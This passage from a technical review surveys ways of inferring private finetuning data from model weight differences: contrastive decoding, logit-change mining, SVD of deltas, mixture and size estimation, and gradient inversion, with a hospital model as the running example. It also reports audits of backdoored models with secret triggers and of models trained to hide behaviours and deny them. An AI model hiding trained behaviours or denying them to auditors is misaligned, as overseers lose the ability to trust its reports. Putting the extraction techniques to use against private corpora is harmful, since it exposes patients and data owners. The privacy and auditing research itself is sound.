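where $\beta$ sets how strongly to amplify the difference. Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives ordinary sampling from the finetuned model. Removing the logarithms turns the score into a weight, $p_{\text{ft}}^{1+\beta}/p_{\text{base}}^{\beta}$, and the method samples tokens in proportion to these weights. The default is $\beta = 1$, which makes the weight $p_{\text{ft}}^2/p_{\text{base}}$. Suppose three tokens could come next:

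| Token | Finetuned model | Base model | Weight at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 10 |

The finetuned model alone would choose B more often than A. Including the base model's probabilities makes A almost seven times as likely as B, because finetuning made A ten times more probable and did not change B's probability. Without the plausibility cut-off, C would become more likely than both, even though the finetuned model gives it a probability of 0.001. By default, the cut-off removes tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. If B is the top token, the limit is 0.03, so the cut-off removes C.

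#### What it recovered

The tests used the 20 false-fact models from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, each made by planting one of five sets of facts in one of four models. A language model read the 50 passages and wrote one description of the training data, and a grader scored that description three times. Under the rubric, a description that names only the topic gets 2, one with two to four specific facts gets 4, and one with five or more gets 5.

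Contrastive Decoding Diffing averaged at least 4 on 16 of the 20 models. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 under the same rubric. For a small Gemma model trained on false documents about a drug approval, the description based on generated passages included the drug's name (Relyvrio), the committee's 12–0 vote, the 37% reduction in functional decline and the 6.2 extra months of survival. The description based on the lens correctly mentioned clinical research and drug regulation but included no drug name or figures. Brzozowski and colleagues count 19 wins over the lens, but their results include a tie, so 18 is more accurate. Both methods failed on the cake facts in the largest model.

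The grades also depend on which language model reads the passages. When a different model wrote the descriptions, all 20 averaged at least 4, though individual grades for the hardest case ranged from 1 to 5. The first model had evidently missed some of the information in the passages.

The method also takes little compute. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 17 seconds for each of the smaller models, including grading, while the lens took 48 minutes. The 32-billion-parameter model took a minute and a half.

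#### How much the base model adds

Brzozowski and colleagues varied $\beta$ and the cut-off on their smallest and largest models. The table gives the average grade over the five sets of facts.

| $\beta$ | Gemma-3-1B, cut-off 0.1 | Gemma-3-1B, no cut-off | Qwen3-32B, cut-off 0.1 | Qwen3-32B, no cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (finetuned model only) | 3.71 | 2.84 | 1.82 | 3.13 |
| 1 | 4.31 | 3.60 | 3.49 | 3.96 |
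| 2 | 4.44 | 3.02 | 4.11 | 4.36 |
| 10 | 4.49 | 2.78 | 3.62 | 3.27 |

The small model leaks a lot even without comparison to its base model. With bare text and a start such as "The", it scored an average of 3.71, so hiding the base model would do little to protect the finetuning data. The large model scored 1.82 in the same setting, below the score for a correct topic. The researchers attribute this to a large model's general knowledge, which masks the effects of finetuning until the comparison amplifies them.

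Comparing against the base model explains only part of the jump from 1.82, because ordinary sampling from the large model scored 3.13 without the cut-off. A large model spreads probability over many continuations after "The", so the tokens that finetuning promoted may each have a small probability, and the cut-off would then remove them. With a stricter cut-off of 0.5, the large model's grades fell to between 1.00 and 1.87. With each method at its best settings, comparing against the base model raised the large model's grade from 3.13 to 4.36 and the small model's from 3.71 to 4.49.

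An outsider can't see the private finetuning data, so they can't check which settings recover it best. But each run takes only a minute or two, so they can try all the settings and look for details that recur across runs.

#### Finetuning on reasoning exercises

The method also worked on training data other than planted facts. The researchers finetuned a separate copy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on each of four public collections of reasoning exercises, with a single pass over the data. CLadder has questions about cause and probability, COPA about the likelier cause or effect of an event, Corr2Cause about what follows from a set of correlations, and TRAM about dates and times. They finetuned a fifth copy on all four collections. They then trained a second version of each model on answers that included written-out reasoning.

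All four models trained on a single collection without written-out reasoning got the top grade, and the mixed model got 4. The versions with reasoning scored between 3 and 5, because the descriptions often omitted that the training answers contained reasoning. The lens scored 1 or 2 in nearly every case. For CLadder, it led to the detailed but wrong conclusion that the model was trained to certify people for disability benefits. The passages generated from the same model contained CLadder's stock phrase "self-contained, hypothetical world" and nonsense words from its questions, such as "pexu" and "rukz".

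Unlike the earlier grades, these depend on features that every example in a collection shares. A top grade required matching the type of task, the kind of reasoning and the layout of the questions. The passages also contained complete exercises with their own numbers and dates, but the researchers did not report whether those exercises were in the training data. For the hospital, the equivalent would be reconstructing the template of its discharge letters.

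### A name that nobody planted

The passages from the false-fact models repeatedly mentioned a Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She was a baking researcher in one set, the chair of a drug committee in another, and elsewhere a chief technology officer, a political analyst and a chemist who studied concrete. She does not exist and was not among the planted facts. Claude Sonnet, the language model that wrote the training documents, had repeatedly used the name for experts. The finetuned models learned it along with the planted facts, and Contrastive Decoding Diffing recovered it.

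Brzozowski and colleagues searched the training documents for the name:

| False facts about | Training documents with the name | Generated passages with the name |
|---|---|---|
| A drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Comments in computer code | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| A vote in Kansas | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

In the first four sets, the share of passages ranges from a third of the share of documents to slightly above it. In the concrete passages, the name competed with another planted, fictional one, Dr. Marina Castelletti, which appears in 98.9% of those documents. The cake result remains unexplained. The researchers suggest that another model may have added the name when it rewrote the documents in a second step, in a version that their search did not cover. Either way, an outsider can't safely use the passages to estimate how common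 something is in the corpus, since the estimate here would be wrong by a factor of 98.

Habits like this can identify the model that wrote a synthetic corpus. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports which names Claude models give to invented characters and how these names change between versions. A version from May 2025 produced the name Elena Rodriguez in 17% of responses and its later replacement, Elena Vasquez, in 30%. By October 2025, Elena Rodriguez had disappeared from every version tested. A name recovered from a finetuned model could therefore indicate roughly when someone generated its training data, and with which model. If a company says it trained on real customer conversations but the same invented customer keeps turning up, the claim looks doubtful. In six of the 20 descriptions, the language model that read the passages described the documents as synthetic without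 being asked, in some cases because one person held too many incompatible jobs.

In a corpus of real documents, the recurring names belong to real people. The name of a consultant who signs a quarter of a ward's letters would be about as exposed as Dr. Rodriguez's name in the documents about Kansas. Deleting patients' names would not remove the consultant's name or the clinic's address in the letterhead.

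### Counting raised tokens on ordinary text

Generated passages can contain only tokens with a realistic chance of appearing. Finetuning also raises tokens that remain far too unlikely to be written, and Kocher and colleagues make use of these in *Diff Mining*. Their method generates no text. It runs both models over ordinary web pages and, at each position, computes the change in every token's logit:

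$$\Delta_v(x) = z_v^{\text{ft}}(x) - z_v^{\text{base}}(x).$$

The method usually uses the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 pages, which gives 30,000 contexts. For each context, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how many lists each token appears on. The tokens with the highest counts describe the finetuning. Averaging the logit changes instead gave noisy results or none.

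In the cake-baking model, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. That rise makes a token about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose logit did not change. If "cake" started with one chance in ten million of coming next in an article about tax law, it would still almost never appear there after the rise, but the count would pick up the change. The tokens that appeared on the most lists for one such model included "Technique", "Professional" and "Frozen". "Frozen" is a clue to a planted fact, that bakers should use butter straight from the freezer.

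The method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens on the cake-baking models, including those whose training data had been diluted with ordinary text. It also recovered "selfies", "photographers" and "emojis" from a Taboo model whose secret word was "smile".

#### Separating several topics

A single list mixes topics, just as an average activation difference does. To separate them, the researchers arrange the logit changes in a matrix $M$, with one row for each context and one column for each token, and keep only the largest increases in each row. They then look for two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product comes close to $M$:

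$$M \approx WH.$$

Each row of $H$ represents a topic as a weight for every token, and $W$ gives the strength of each topic in each context. This technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, is often used to sort documents by subject. It relies on the probabilities of tokens from the same topic tending to rise in the same contexts.

The researchers tried the technique with five topics on a model that had learned false facts about both cakes and code comments. One topic collected baking words in English and Chinese. Another contained programming words and one stray "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of capitalized fragments from the headings of the training documents. The last two grouped tokens by spelling, such as common word endings, and did not reveal the subject. An outsider would have to guess the number of topics and then decide which to ignore. With the hospital's model, the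 technique might separate oncology from HIV care if the two sets of words become more probable in different contexts.

#### Fifty-two hidden beliefs

A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from an auditing exercise. Its developers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it not to reveal them. One was that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Diff Mining returned tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. These tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements.

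The researchers had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An outsider who saw "chocolate" would learn that finetuning had something to do with chocolate, but not what the rule was. To find out, they would have to question the model about chocolate.

The choice of text also affected which words were recovered. Multilingual text revealed colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems revealed "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. Someone who already suspects that a model was trained on clinical notes would probably get better results from public medical articles than from random web pages.

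The outsider could also use the counts to choose how the generated passages begin. If the counts point to chemotherapy, the outsider can start a passage with "Chemotherapy protocol" instead of "The". Nobody has measured how much this helps on a modern finetune, but in the newsgroup experiment the single word "Turkey" made the difference between missing a phrase and ranking it second.

### Planted facts and single records

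Brzozowski and colleagues call their results "verbatim" recovery, meaning that the description contained the right names and numbers. The grader counted facts in a summary and did not compare the generated passages with the training documents word for word, and the rubric allowed small inventions if the main facts were there.

One passage recovered from a cake-baking model contains the planted temperature but changes the claim about it. The planted claim is that professional bakers recommend an oven at 450°F, while the passage attributes that temperature to traditional recipes and presents its own method as an improvement on them. The model still received grades of 5, 4 and 5 because the figure recurred throughout the other passages, along with several more of the planted facts. In a medical corpus, a correct drug name in a false sentence could seriously harm the person the sentence mentions.

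More importantly, the facts came from the same highly repetitive corpora that made the lens's task easy. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), the study that produced these models, found that models learn false facts best when the training documents agree with one another and assert the claim directly, and that it matters much less whether the documents look realistic. Other researchers also rely on heavy repetition. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes 25 such models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

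A patient's letter gets no such reinforcement, because the other letters don't repeat its contents and, if anything, pull the model towards the average letter. The newsgroup experiment is the closest evidence here on rare text. Its phrases occurred two to six times, and the search found none of the four tested without being given at least the first word. Those networks were tiny by current standards, so the result doesn't establish what a large model would leak.

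Generating random passages would be an inefficient way to find one particular letter, even if every passage were a perfect copy of a training document. With 40,000 documents, 50 copies drawn at random would have about a 1 in 800 chance of including that letter. At the speed measured for the small models, an outsider could generate 40,000 passages in about four hours, and in this ideal case they would include the letter with a probability of 63%. Computing time is therefore not much of an obstacle. It is harder to get accurate copies at all and to distinguish them from passages the model invented.

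Accurate copies are hard to recover because a single early difference can change the rest of the text. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) describes this problem in finetuned models prompted with their own training questions. If the training answer began with the programming keyword "def" and the model begins with "Here's", the rest tends to differ more and more from the original. A planted fact can still be recovered after such differences because thousands of documents state it in different contexts, so a passage can open as a recipe, a lecture or a press release and still include 450°F. To reproduce a letter that occurs only once in the data, the model has to choose nearly every word correctly.

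## What the weight difference says about the corpus as a whole

Activation and probability differences show only the changes that appear when the models run on the outsider's chosen text. The weight delta contains every change, but as billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers have tried to use it to infer what a model learned, how its corpus divides between subjects and how many samples the corpus contained. These methods estimate general properties of the corpus and do not recover its texts.

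### The main directions of the change

Singular value decomposition writes the delta of one weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top a)\,u_i.$$

The second formula gives the change in the layer's output for an input activation $a$. Each $v_i$ is a pattern in the input that the layer now responds to, $u_i$ is what the layer adds in response, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of that response. By convention, the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest.

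*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) gives a simple case that explains why the strongest parts should correspond to new behaviour. Suppose training keeps adjusting a matrix on one fixed input $a$. Every step adds $g_t a^\top$, where $g_t$ depends on the current error, so the total change is $(\sum_t g_t)\,a^\top$, which has only one part however long training lasts. Real inputs vary, and their updates point in many directions. Updates that recur, because thousands of samples share a phrase or a subject, should add up to a strong part, while the others spread over many weak ones. But a new behaviour won't necessarily get its own direction.

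The method takes the 20 strongest output directions $u_i$ from each of two matrices in every layer. It runs ordinary chats through the finetuned model and records the normal range of alignment between the activations and each direction. It then flags any text that produces an alignment outside that range.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models with backdoors, which refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. The method flagged 93% to 100% of the attacks in eight of nine setups, and 67% in the ninth, a LoRA model with several triggers. The researchers attribute the lower rate to trigger words that were also common in the ordinary chats, but retraining the model with rarer triggers raised it only to 70%. The false alarm rate stayed below 1%, compared with below 1.2% in an earlier version of *Watch the Weights*.

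They also tested three models whose developers had trained them to forget a subject. The method flagged 91% of the questions about Harry Potter, 95.42% of the requests for harmful content and 36% of the questions about hazardous biology and computer security. Training a model to avoid a subject can therefore make that subject detectable from the weight difference, which matters to anyone who releases safety-tuned weights.

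In these tests the researchers already had the triggers and the forgotten subjects, but an outsider who doesn't know what to look for has to interpret the directions. To try this, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through three public chat models. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised what the ten most strongly aligned chats had in common, and did the same for the ten at the opposite extreme. In all three models, some directions corresponded to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

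The developers of one of the models, OLMo, had published its finetuning data, so the researchers could compare the directions with it. Midjourney prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data, yet three of roughly a thousand directions matched them. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% and matched none, while mathematics made up 4.8% to 7.7% and matched 15. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that OLMo remained poor at school mathematics, so the data may have been there without changing the model much. If so, the directions reflect what the model learned, and an outsider can't count them to estimate what the corpus contained. The Midjourney result is also less surprising given that all three models processed the same chats, since a subject that is common in those chats has more chances to turn up at the extremes.

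The method doesn't require guessing the topic, but the texts run through the model must include something similar to the hidden corpus. A million general chats probably include questions about cancer but may not include anything like a discharge letter.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

An outsider can also skip the search for matching text and question a simplified model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method called SVD rank truncation, which replaces the delta of every matrix with its strongest part:

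$$W_{\text{base}} + \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top.$$

The test models came from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as opposing the regulation of AI. These models were trained not to admit the behaviour when asked. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* (2026) describes the method in detail. The researchers asked each truncated model 15 questions that invited it to confess to an odd habit. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if one of them was right.

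The success rate was 85% to 98% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% for models that had learned it from example conversations, which was no better than earlier methods. One of the models gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company. The full model's answer mentioned only hedging too much. The truncated model's answer was that it might be too agreeable with people who mention certain professional affiliations.

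The researchers suspect that the strongest part of the delta holds the behaviour and the weaker parts hold the training not to confess. They support this with the stable rank,

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

which is 1 if the delta has a single part and 2 if it has two equally strong ones. In the adapter they examined most closely, most matrices fell between 1 and 2. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

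The result on example conversations may be weak simply because models trained on them could rarely describe their habits in the first place, and removing the concealment can't add that ability. Before the training not to confess, these models confessed 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for models trained on documents. A hospital's model is probably closer to the conversation-trained models, because discharge letters are examples of a kind of writing and don't describe the corpus they belong to.

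The method also relies on there being one main thing to find. On a model with 52 planted biases, like the one in the *Diff Mining* test, the strongest part alone revealed none, and the two or three strongest parts together revealed three. All the models in these tests were LoRA finetunes, so the results may not carry over to full finetuning. With this method, the outsider doesn't need to guess the subject, but comparing next-token scores found the hidden behaviours about as well.

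### Training a model to describe its own change

Asking a finetuned model about its training often fails, because nothing taught it to answer such questions. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) supply the missing training. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts with many finetuned versions $M_1, \ldots, M_n$ of one base model, each with a known correct answer $y_i$ to a fixed question $q$, such as "What topic were you trained on?" It then trains a single LoRA adapter $A$ that makes all of them answer correctly:

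$$\min_A\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{M_i + A}(y_i \mid q).$$

The adapter is the same for every model, so only the weight deltas can account for the different answers. If the adapter generalizes, the outsider can add it to a finetuned model that wasn't used to train the adapter and ask the same question.

For one test, the researchers made 4,760 small finetunes, each with its own hidden topic. One of these models brings basketball into its answers only when the user's message begins with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of the finetunes and tested it on the other 100.

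For a second test, they made 8,860 finetunes, each trained on 100 invented news stories about the same event. The stories shared a headline that appeared in none of them, and the adapter had to produce it. They again kept 100 finetunes for testing. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the average grades for Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters.

| Method | Hidden topic | News headline |
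|---|---|---|
| Asking the finetuned model directly | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |

Each adapter worked very well on the kind of finetune it had trained on and failed on the other kind. Goel and colleagues call an adapter "essentially useless" outside its own setting in the version they published in 2026, and suggest that larger and more varied training sets might help. Within its setting, an adapter trained only on rank-1 finetunes also worked on LoRA finetunes of higher rank. On full finetunes, it did well for a Gemma model and less well for Qwen3-4B.

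Goel and colleagues also trained the adapter to report the three-digit code that unlocks each hidden topic. It got none of the 100 test codes right on any of five models. The information must be in the weights, since the model responds to the right code and ignores wrong ones. But recognising an input is different from producing it, and they compare the task to recovering a password from its scrambled form. The result is weak evidence about whether an adapter could report the numbers in a hospital's notes, because a model trained on the full notes learns to write those numbers as well as recognise them.

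The test topics were new to the adapter, so the outsider doesn't have to guess the topic. They do have to guess the kind of finetune and then train thousands of finetunes of that kind on the same base. For a popular base this could be worthwhile, because one adapter would work for every finetune of that kind. However, the evidence so far comes from finetunes with one topic or one event each, while a hospital's notes cover too many subjects to sum up in a single headline.

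### Estimating the shares of different subjects

In some corpora, the proportion of each kind of data is more sensitive than the overall subject. For example, a hospital might not want to reveal what share of its notes came from its HIV clinic. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates such shares from the weights of the base and finetuned models.

The outsider begins with a list of candidate domains and some sample texts from each. The method then creates a series of pseudo-checkpoints, which are blends of the two models that stand in for the unknown stages of training:

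$$\tilde\theta_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha_t\,\theta_{\text{ft}}.$$

The experiments used 15 of them, with $\alpha_t$ rising in even steps between 0 and 1. At each one, the method calculates how training on a sample $x$ would move the weights, and how far that movement goes towards the finetuned model:

$$m_t(x) = \frac{-\nabla_\theta \ell(x;\tilde\theta_t)^\top(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\tilde\theta_t)}{\lVert\theta_{\text{ft}}-\tilde\theta_t\rVert}.$$

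Here $\ell$ is the loss on the sample. If the corpus contained many texts like $x$, the score should be high. Isonuma and Titov use nearly the same product of a gradient and the weight delta to explain contrastive generation, and Morris and colleagues use it to search for public text that could replace a hidden corpus.

The method rescales the scores at each pseudo-checkpoint and averages them within each domain to produce the footprint matrix, which has one row per domain and one column per pseudo-checkpoint. A readout then turns this matrix into shares that add up to one. The simple readout averages each row and applies a softmax. The trained readout is a small neural network that learns from finetunes with known mixtures.

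Huang, Goyal and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2-Small, two small language models from before 2020. They used four public datasets of labelled texts and treated each label as a domain. For each dataset, they finetuned both models on 40 mixtures of 5,000 texts. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average gap between the estimated and true share of a domain.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2-Small |
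|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Counting the samples that look like members | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, simple readout | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, trained readout | 0.046 | 0.104 |

The WARP figures are for the best way of blending the models. On BERT, the simple readout did worse than counting likely members, although the paper states that the readout beat every alternative.

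An error of 0.046 means that the estimated shares are off by 4.6 percentage points on average. If four domains make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a corpus, a typical estimate might be 45%, 26%, 24% and 5%. The domains are in the right order, but the smallest is off by half. With an error of 0.104, the estimate might be 30%, 40%, 10% and 20%, so the wrong domain appears largest. Both 0.046 and 0.104 are averages over datasets with three to ten domains. On the four-domain dataset, a collection of news stories, the best errors were 0.031 for BERT and 0.115 for GPT-2-Small, compared with 0.179 for guessing equal shares. If a tenth of a hospital's notes concern HIV, an error of 0.115 is larger than that share.

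WARP needs more prior knowledge than the other ways of analysing the weight delta, because the outsider must list all the domains and have labelled samples of each from the same source as the corpus. The shares must add up to one, so if a domain were missing from the list, its share would go to the others. The test domains were also unusually tidy, and in one dataset they were the star ratings of reviews. The researchers leave large models, corpora with dozens of domains and training in several stages to future work.

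### Counting what the model writes

For a single proportion, a simpler method doesn't use the weight difference. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, finetuned models on conversations between patients and doctors, then tried to infer the share of female patients and the shares with certain diagnoses. They had each model generate 2,000 texts from each of three openings, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", and used GPT-4o to label every text.

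The results depended on what the model had learned to write. When an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had trained on whole conversations, its estimates of the share of women were off by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. When it had trained only on the doctors' answers, they were off by 6 to 24 percentage points, because the patient's sex usually appears in the patient's own message. A hospital that trains on complete notes is therefore more exposed to this kind of leak.

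For diagnoses, the model trained on whole conversations was off by 0.6 percentage points for mental disorders, which made up 5.1% of the corpus, by 1.8 points for digestive disorders, which made up 12.7%, and by 4.6 points for childbirth, which made up 10.6%. The base model hardly ever wrote about childbirth, and the researchers suspect that earlier safety training had discouraged the subject.

The passages mentioning Dr. Elena Rodriguez were a poor guide to how common the name was, but they came from a method that deliberately exaggerates what finetuning changed. Ordinary sampling doesn't exaggerate, and a model trained on whole texts learns to produce each kind of text about as often as it occurs in the corpus. An outsider who wants to estimate how common each kind is may therefore do better to sample from the finetuned model alone, without using the base model.

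The base model also helped in a more demanding attack. The outsider finetunes dozens of copies of it on similar data with known shares of women, then trains a predictor on how the share affects the frequency of words such as "his" and "ovaries". For the Llama 3 model trained only on answers, this reduced the error to between 7 and 11 points. In a test on an older Llama model, finetuning copies of the wrong base raised the error from about 7 points to 20 at two of the three ratios tested. The attack also assumes that the outsider knows the size of the corpus and the training procedure, and has data that differs from the corpus only in the share of women.

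Both attacks require the outsider to decide in advance what to measure. Counting also requires an opening that suits the corpus, though the outsider can often get one from the model card or the methods that reveal the topic.

A publisher can make the counting attack less accurate by changing what the model writes. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) further trained models that had been trained on whole conversations, pushing the share of women in their output towards 50%. The more effective of two versions raised the attack's error from 3.5 to 17 points. The paper tested only attacks that use the model's output. Someone who has the weights might be able to separate the original finetuning from the correction, because the weight delta contains both.

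### Estimating the number of samples

The size of a corpus can itself be secret, and an attacker who knows it can work out how many records remain to be found. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) showed that the weight difference can reveal this size, though they showed it only for models that generate images. When they finetuned Stable Diffusion on one to six images with all other settings fixed, fewer images produced larger changes in the weights. They attribute this to the model overfitting a small set faster.

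The method compares each layer's singular values with those of finetunes whose dataset size is known. Each layer's closest match counts as one vote for the dataset size.

| Possible numbers of images | Exactly right | Average error, in images |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 69% | 0.36 |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 86% | 1.48 |
| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 92% | 41.77 |

The method chose from five or six possible sizes, which is much easier than estimating an unknown number. Adding mirror images of the training pictures cut the accuracy in the middle row from 86% to 60%.

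The outsider doesn't need to know what the pictures show, because the test subjects were different from those in the known finetunes. But they do need a plausible range of sizes and several dozen finetunes made in nearly the same way as the target. These requirements are a serious obstacle for the hospital's model. A large weight delta could come from a small corpus, but it could also come from a higher learning rate or more training steps, and the outsider usually knows neither. The notes in a text corpus also vary widely in length, and many are partly copied from one another, so even a good estimate of how much distinct text the model was trained on would not give the number of patients.

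## Rebuilding training examples from the weight difference

Finetuning on private texts produces the weight difference, so an outsider might try to reconstruct those texts from it. Researchers have done this for a single training step. But a finished finetune takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the methods published so far recover only scattered words from its weight difference or find public texts similar to the private ones. They reveal much less than running the finetuned model does.

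### What one training step leaves in the weights

For each text $x_i$ in a batch of $n$, a training step computes the gradient $\nabla\ell(x_i;\theta_0)$, the direction in which a change to the weights would raise the loss on that text fastest. Plain gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta_1-\theta_0=-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell(x_i;\theta_0).$$

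To test a candidate text, the outsider computes the step that training on it alone would cause and checks how far that step points along the weight delta. If the candidate is $x_k$, one of the texts in the batch, the result is

$$-\nabla\ell(x_k)^\top(\theta_1-\theta_0)=\frac{\eta}{n}\Big(\lVert\nabla\ell(x_k)\rVert^2+\sum_{i\neq k}\nabla\ell(x_k)^\top\nabla\ell(x_i)\Big).$$

The squared term measures the text's match with its own contribution and is never negative. The sum measures its overlap with the rest of the batch. A text from outside the batch has only the overlap. The squared term is easy to detect in a batch of two, but in a batch of ten thousand similar notes the overlap can be far larger, and a new note of the same kind will overlap nearly as much. Strong alignment is therefore good evidence that a text resembles the corpus but much weaker evidence that it was in the corpus.

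### Recovering sentences from shared updates

Participants can see individual training steps in federated learning, where several organisations train one model without exchanging their data. Each computes an update on its own texts, and a server averages the updates and sends everyone the new model. A participant can subtract the new weights from the old ones and divide by the learning rate to get the average gradient.

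*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a federated learning participant first subtracts their own gradient from the average. The matrix that turns input tokens into vectors has one row per token, and in models with a separate output matrix, only the rows for tokens in the batch change. In one test, checking which rows changed revealed 866 of the 921 distinct tokens, with no false positives.

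A beam search then assembles the tokens into candidate sentences, favouring continuations that fit both the gradient and ordinary English. The attacker computes each candidate's gradient and accepts the candidate only if the parts of that gradient appear in the average gradient at a consistent strength. The attacker then subtracts the accepted sentences' gradients from the average and searches the remainder again.

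In a test with a 160-million-parameter model and 128 texts from film reviews, each at most 16 tokens long, the first pass recovered 51 texts exactly. Later passes recovered another 49, and there were no false recoveries. The attack was less reliable on longer texts, and with emails of up to 96 tokens, a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong.

The main limit is the number of tokens in the update compared with the model's hidden dimension, the length of its internal vectors. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from updates with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. As the ratio rose further, recovery fell towards zero. The largest model they tested has a hidden dimension of 4,096, and a billion tokens of clinical notes is about 240,000 times that. Even if a hospital could train on all its notes in one step, this attack would almost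 certainly recover nothing.

In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) attack from the server's side, where the attacker sees one organisation's gradient. They tested long film reviews on a six-billion-parameter model and scored the word overlap between recovered and true text from 0 to 100. With four reviews in the batch, their method scored 89 and an older one, DAGER, 58. With 16 reviews, they scored 76 and 32. Results depend heavily on the set-up. Both methods scored 100 on batches of four short reviews, but neither recovered a single sentence exactly in Shrikanth and colleagues' tests.

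Real federated training usually takes many steps between exchanges. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), four organisations each took 200 steps before every exchange. The researchers prompted the shared models rather than inverting the updates. Given the first 80% of a training email, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model completed the rest almost perfectly in 0.4% of cases during the first ten rounds and 1.5% during the last ten. Favouring tokens whose probability had risen since the previous round increased the leakage. If an organisation publishes intermediate checkpoints of a finetune, outsiders can attack them in much the same way.

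### Why a finished finetune is harder to invert

A hospital that publishes only its final model reveals only the total of its training steps. Each text's gradient depends on the weights at that step, so a note that changed the model a lot in the first pass may hardly change it in the third. An outsider knows only the first and last weights, so they can't compute most of these gradients exactly.

Finetuning also commonly uses Adam, a training algorithm that divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Weights with small gradients can then move about as far as weights with large ones, and the weight difference is no longer a simple sum of gradients. Training examples can also partly cancel each other's effects, as when one note continues "started on" with "cisplatin" and another with "carboplatin".

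Text poses a further difficulty because words can't be adjusted slightly, as pixels can. To reconstruct an image, an attacker can start with a random one and repeatedly make small changes to its pixels until its gradient matches the target. Early attacks on text, which *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) describes, instead adjusted the vectors that represent words. One of them, LAMP, alternated this with a random search over actual words, guided by a language model. LAMP scored 0.1 out of 100 in Li and Li's test on batches of 16 long reviews.

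*MineGrad* (2026) shows that an attacker who tampers with the base model before anyone finetunes it can also recover finetuning data, but an ordinary outsider cannot change the base model.

### Finding public text that does the same job

Morris and colleagues, in their paper on approximating training data, avoid generating text by choosing from text that already exists. Their method, SELECT, searches a public collection for a set of texts whose combined training step would move the base model towards the finetuned one:

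1. The finetuned model labels every public text, for example as sport or business. A gradient depends on the correct answer as well as the text, and public text comes without answers.
2. As in WARP, the outsider blends the two models in different proportions.
3. At each blend, the outsider computes the gradient of every text, using only the last layer to save time.
4. A random matrix compresses each gradient to 4,096 numbers. This nearly preserves the products between vectors, so the outsider can still compare directions.
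5. The outsider adds texts to the set one at a time, each time taking the one that best aligns the total with the weight delta.

If $\tilde\theta_j$ is a blend and $B$ the chosen set, the aim is to find

$$\max_B\;\sum_j\sum_{x\in B}-\nabla\ell(x;\tilde\theta_j)^\top(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\tilde\theta_j).$$

The published formula omits the minus sign. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the formula as written would select texts that move the model away from the finetuned one.

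The formula also doesn't explain why adding texts one at a time helps. It is a plain sum, so the best set would be the texts with the highest individual scores, which tend to be alike. Suppose the delta is three parts sport and one part politics. The four highest-scoring texts could all be about sport, while choosing texts whose total matches the delta's direction would give three about sport and one about politics. Adding texts one at a time produced very different results from taking the top scorers, so the researchers' code presumably matches directions.

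#### How useful the substitutes were

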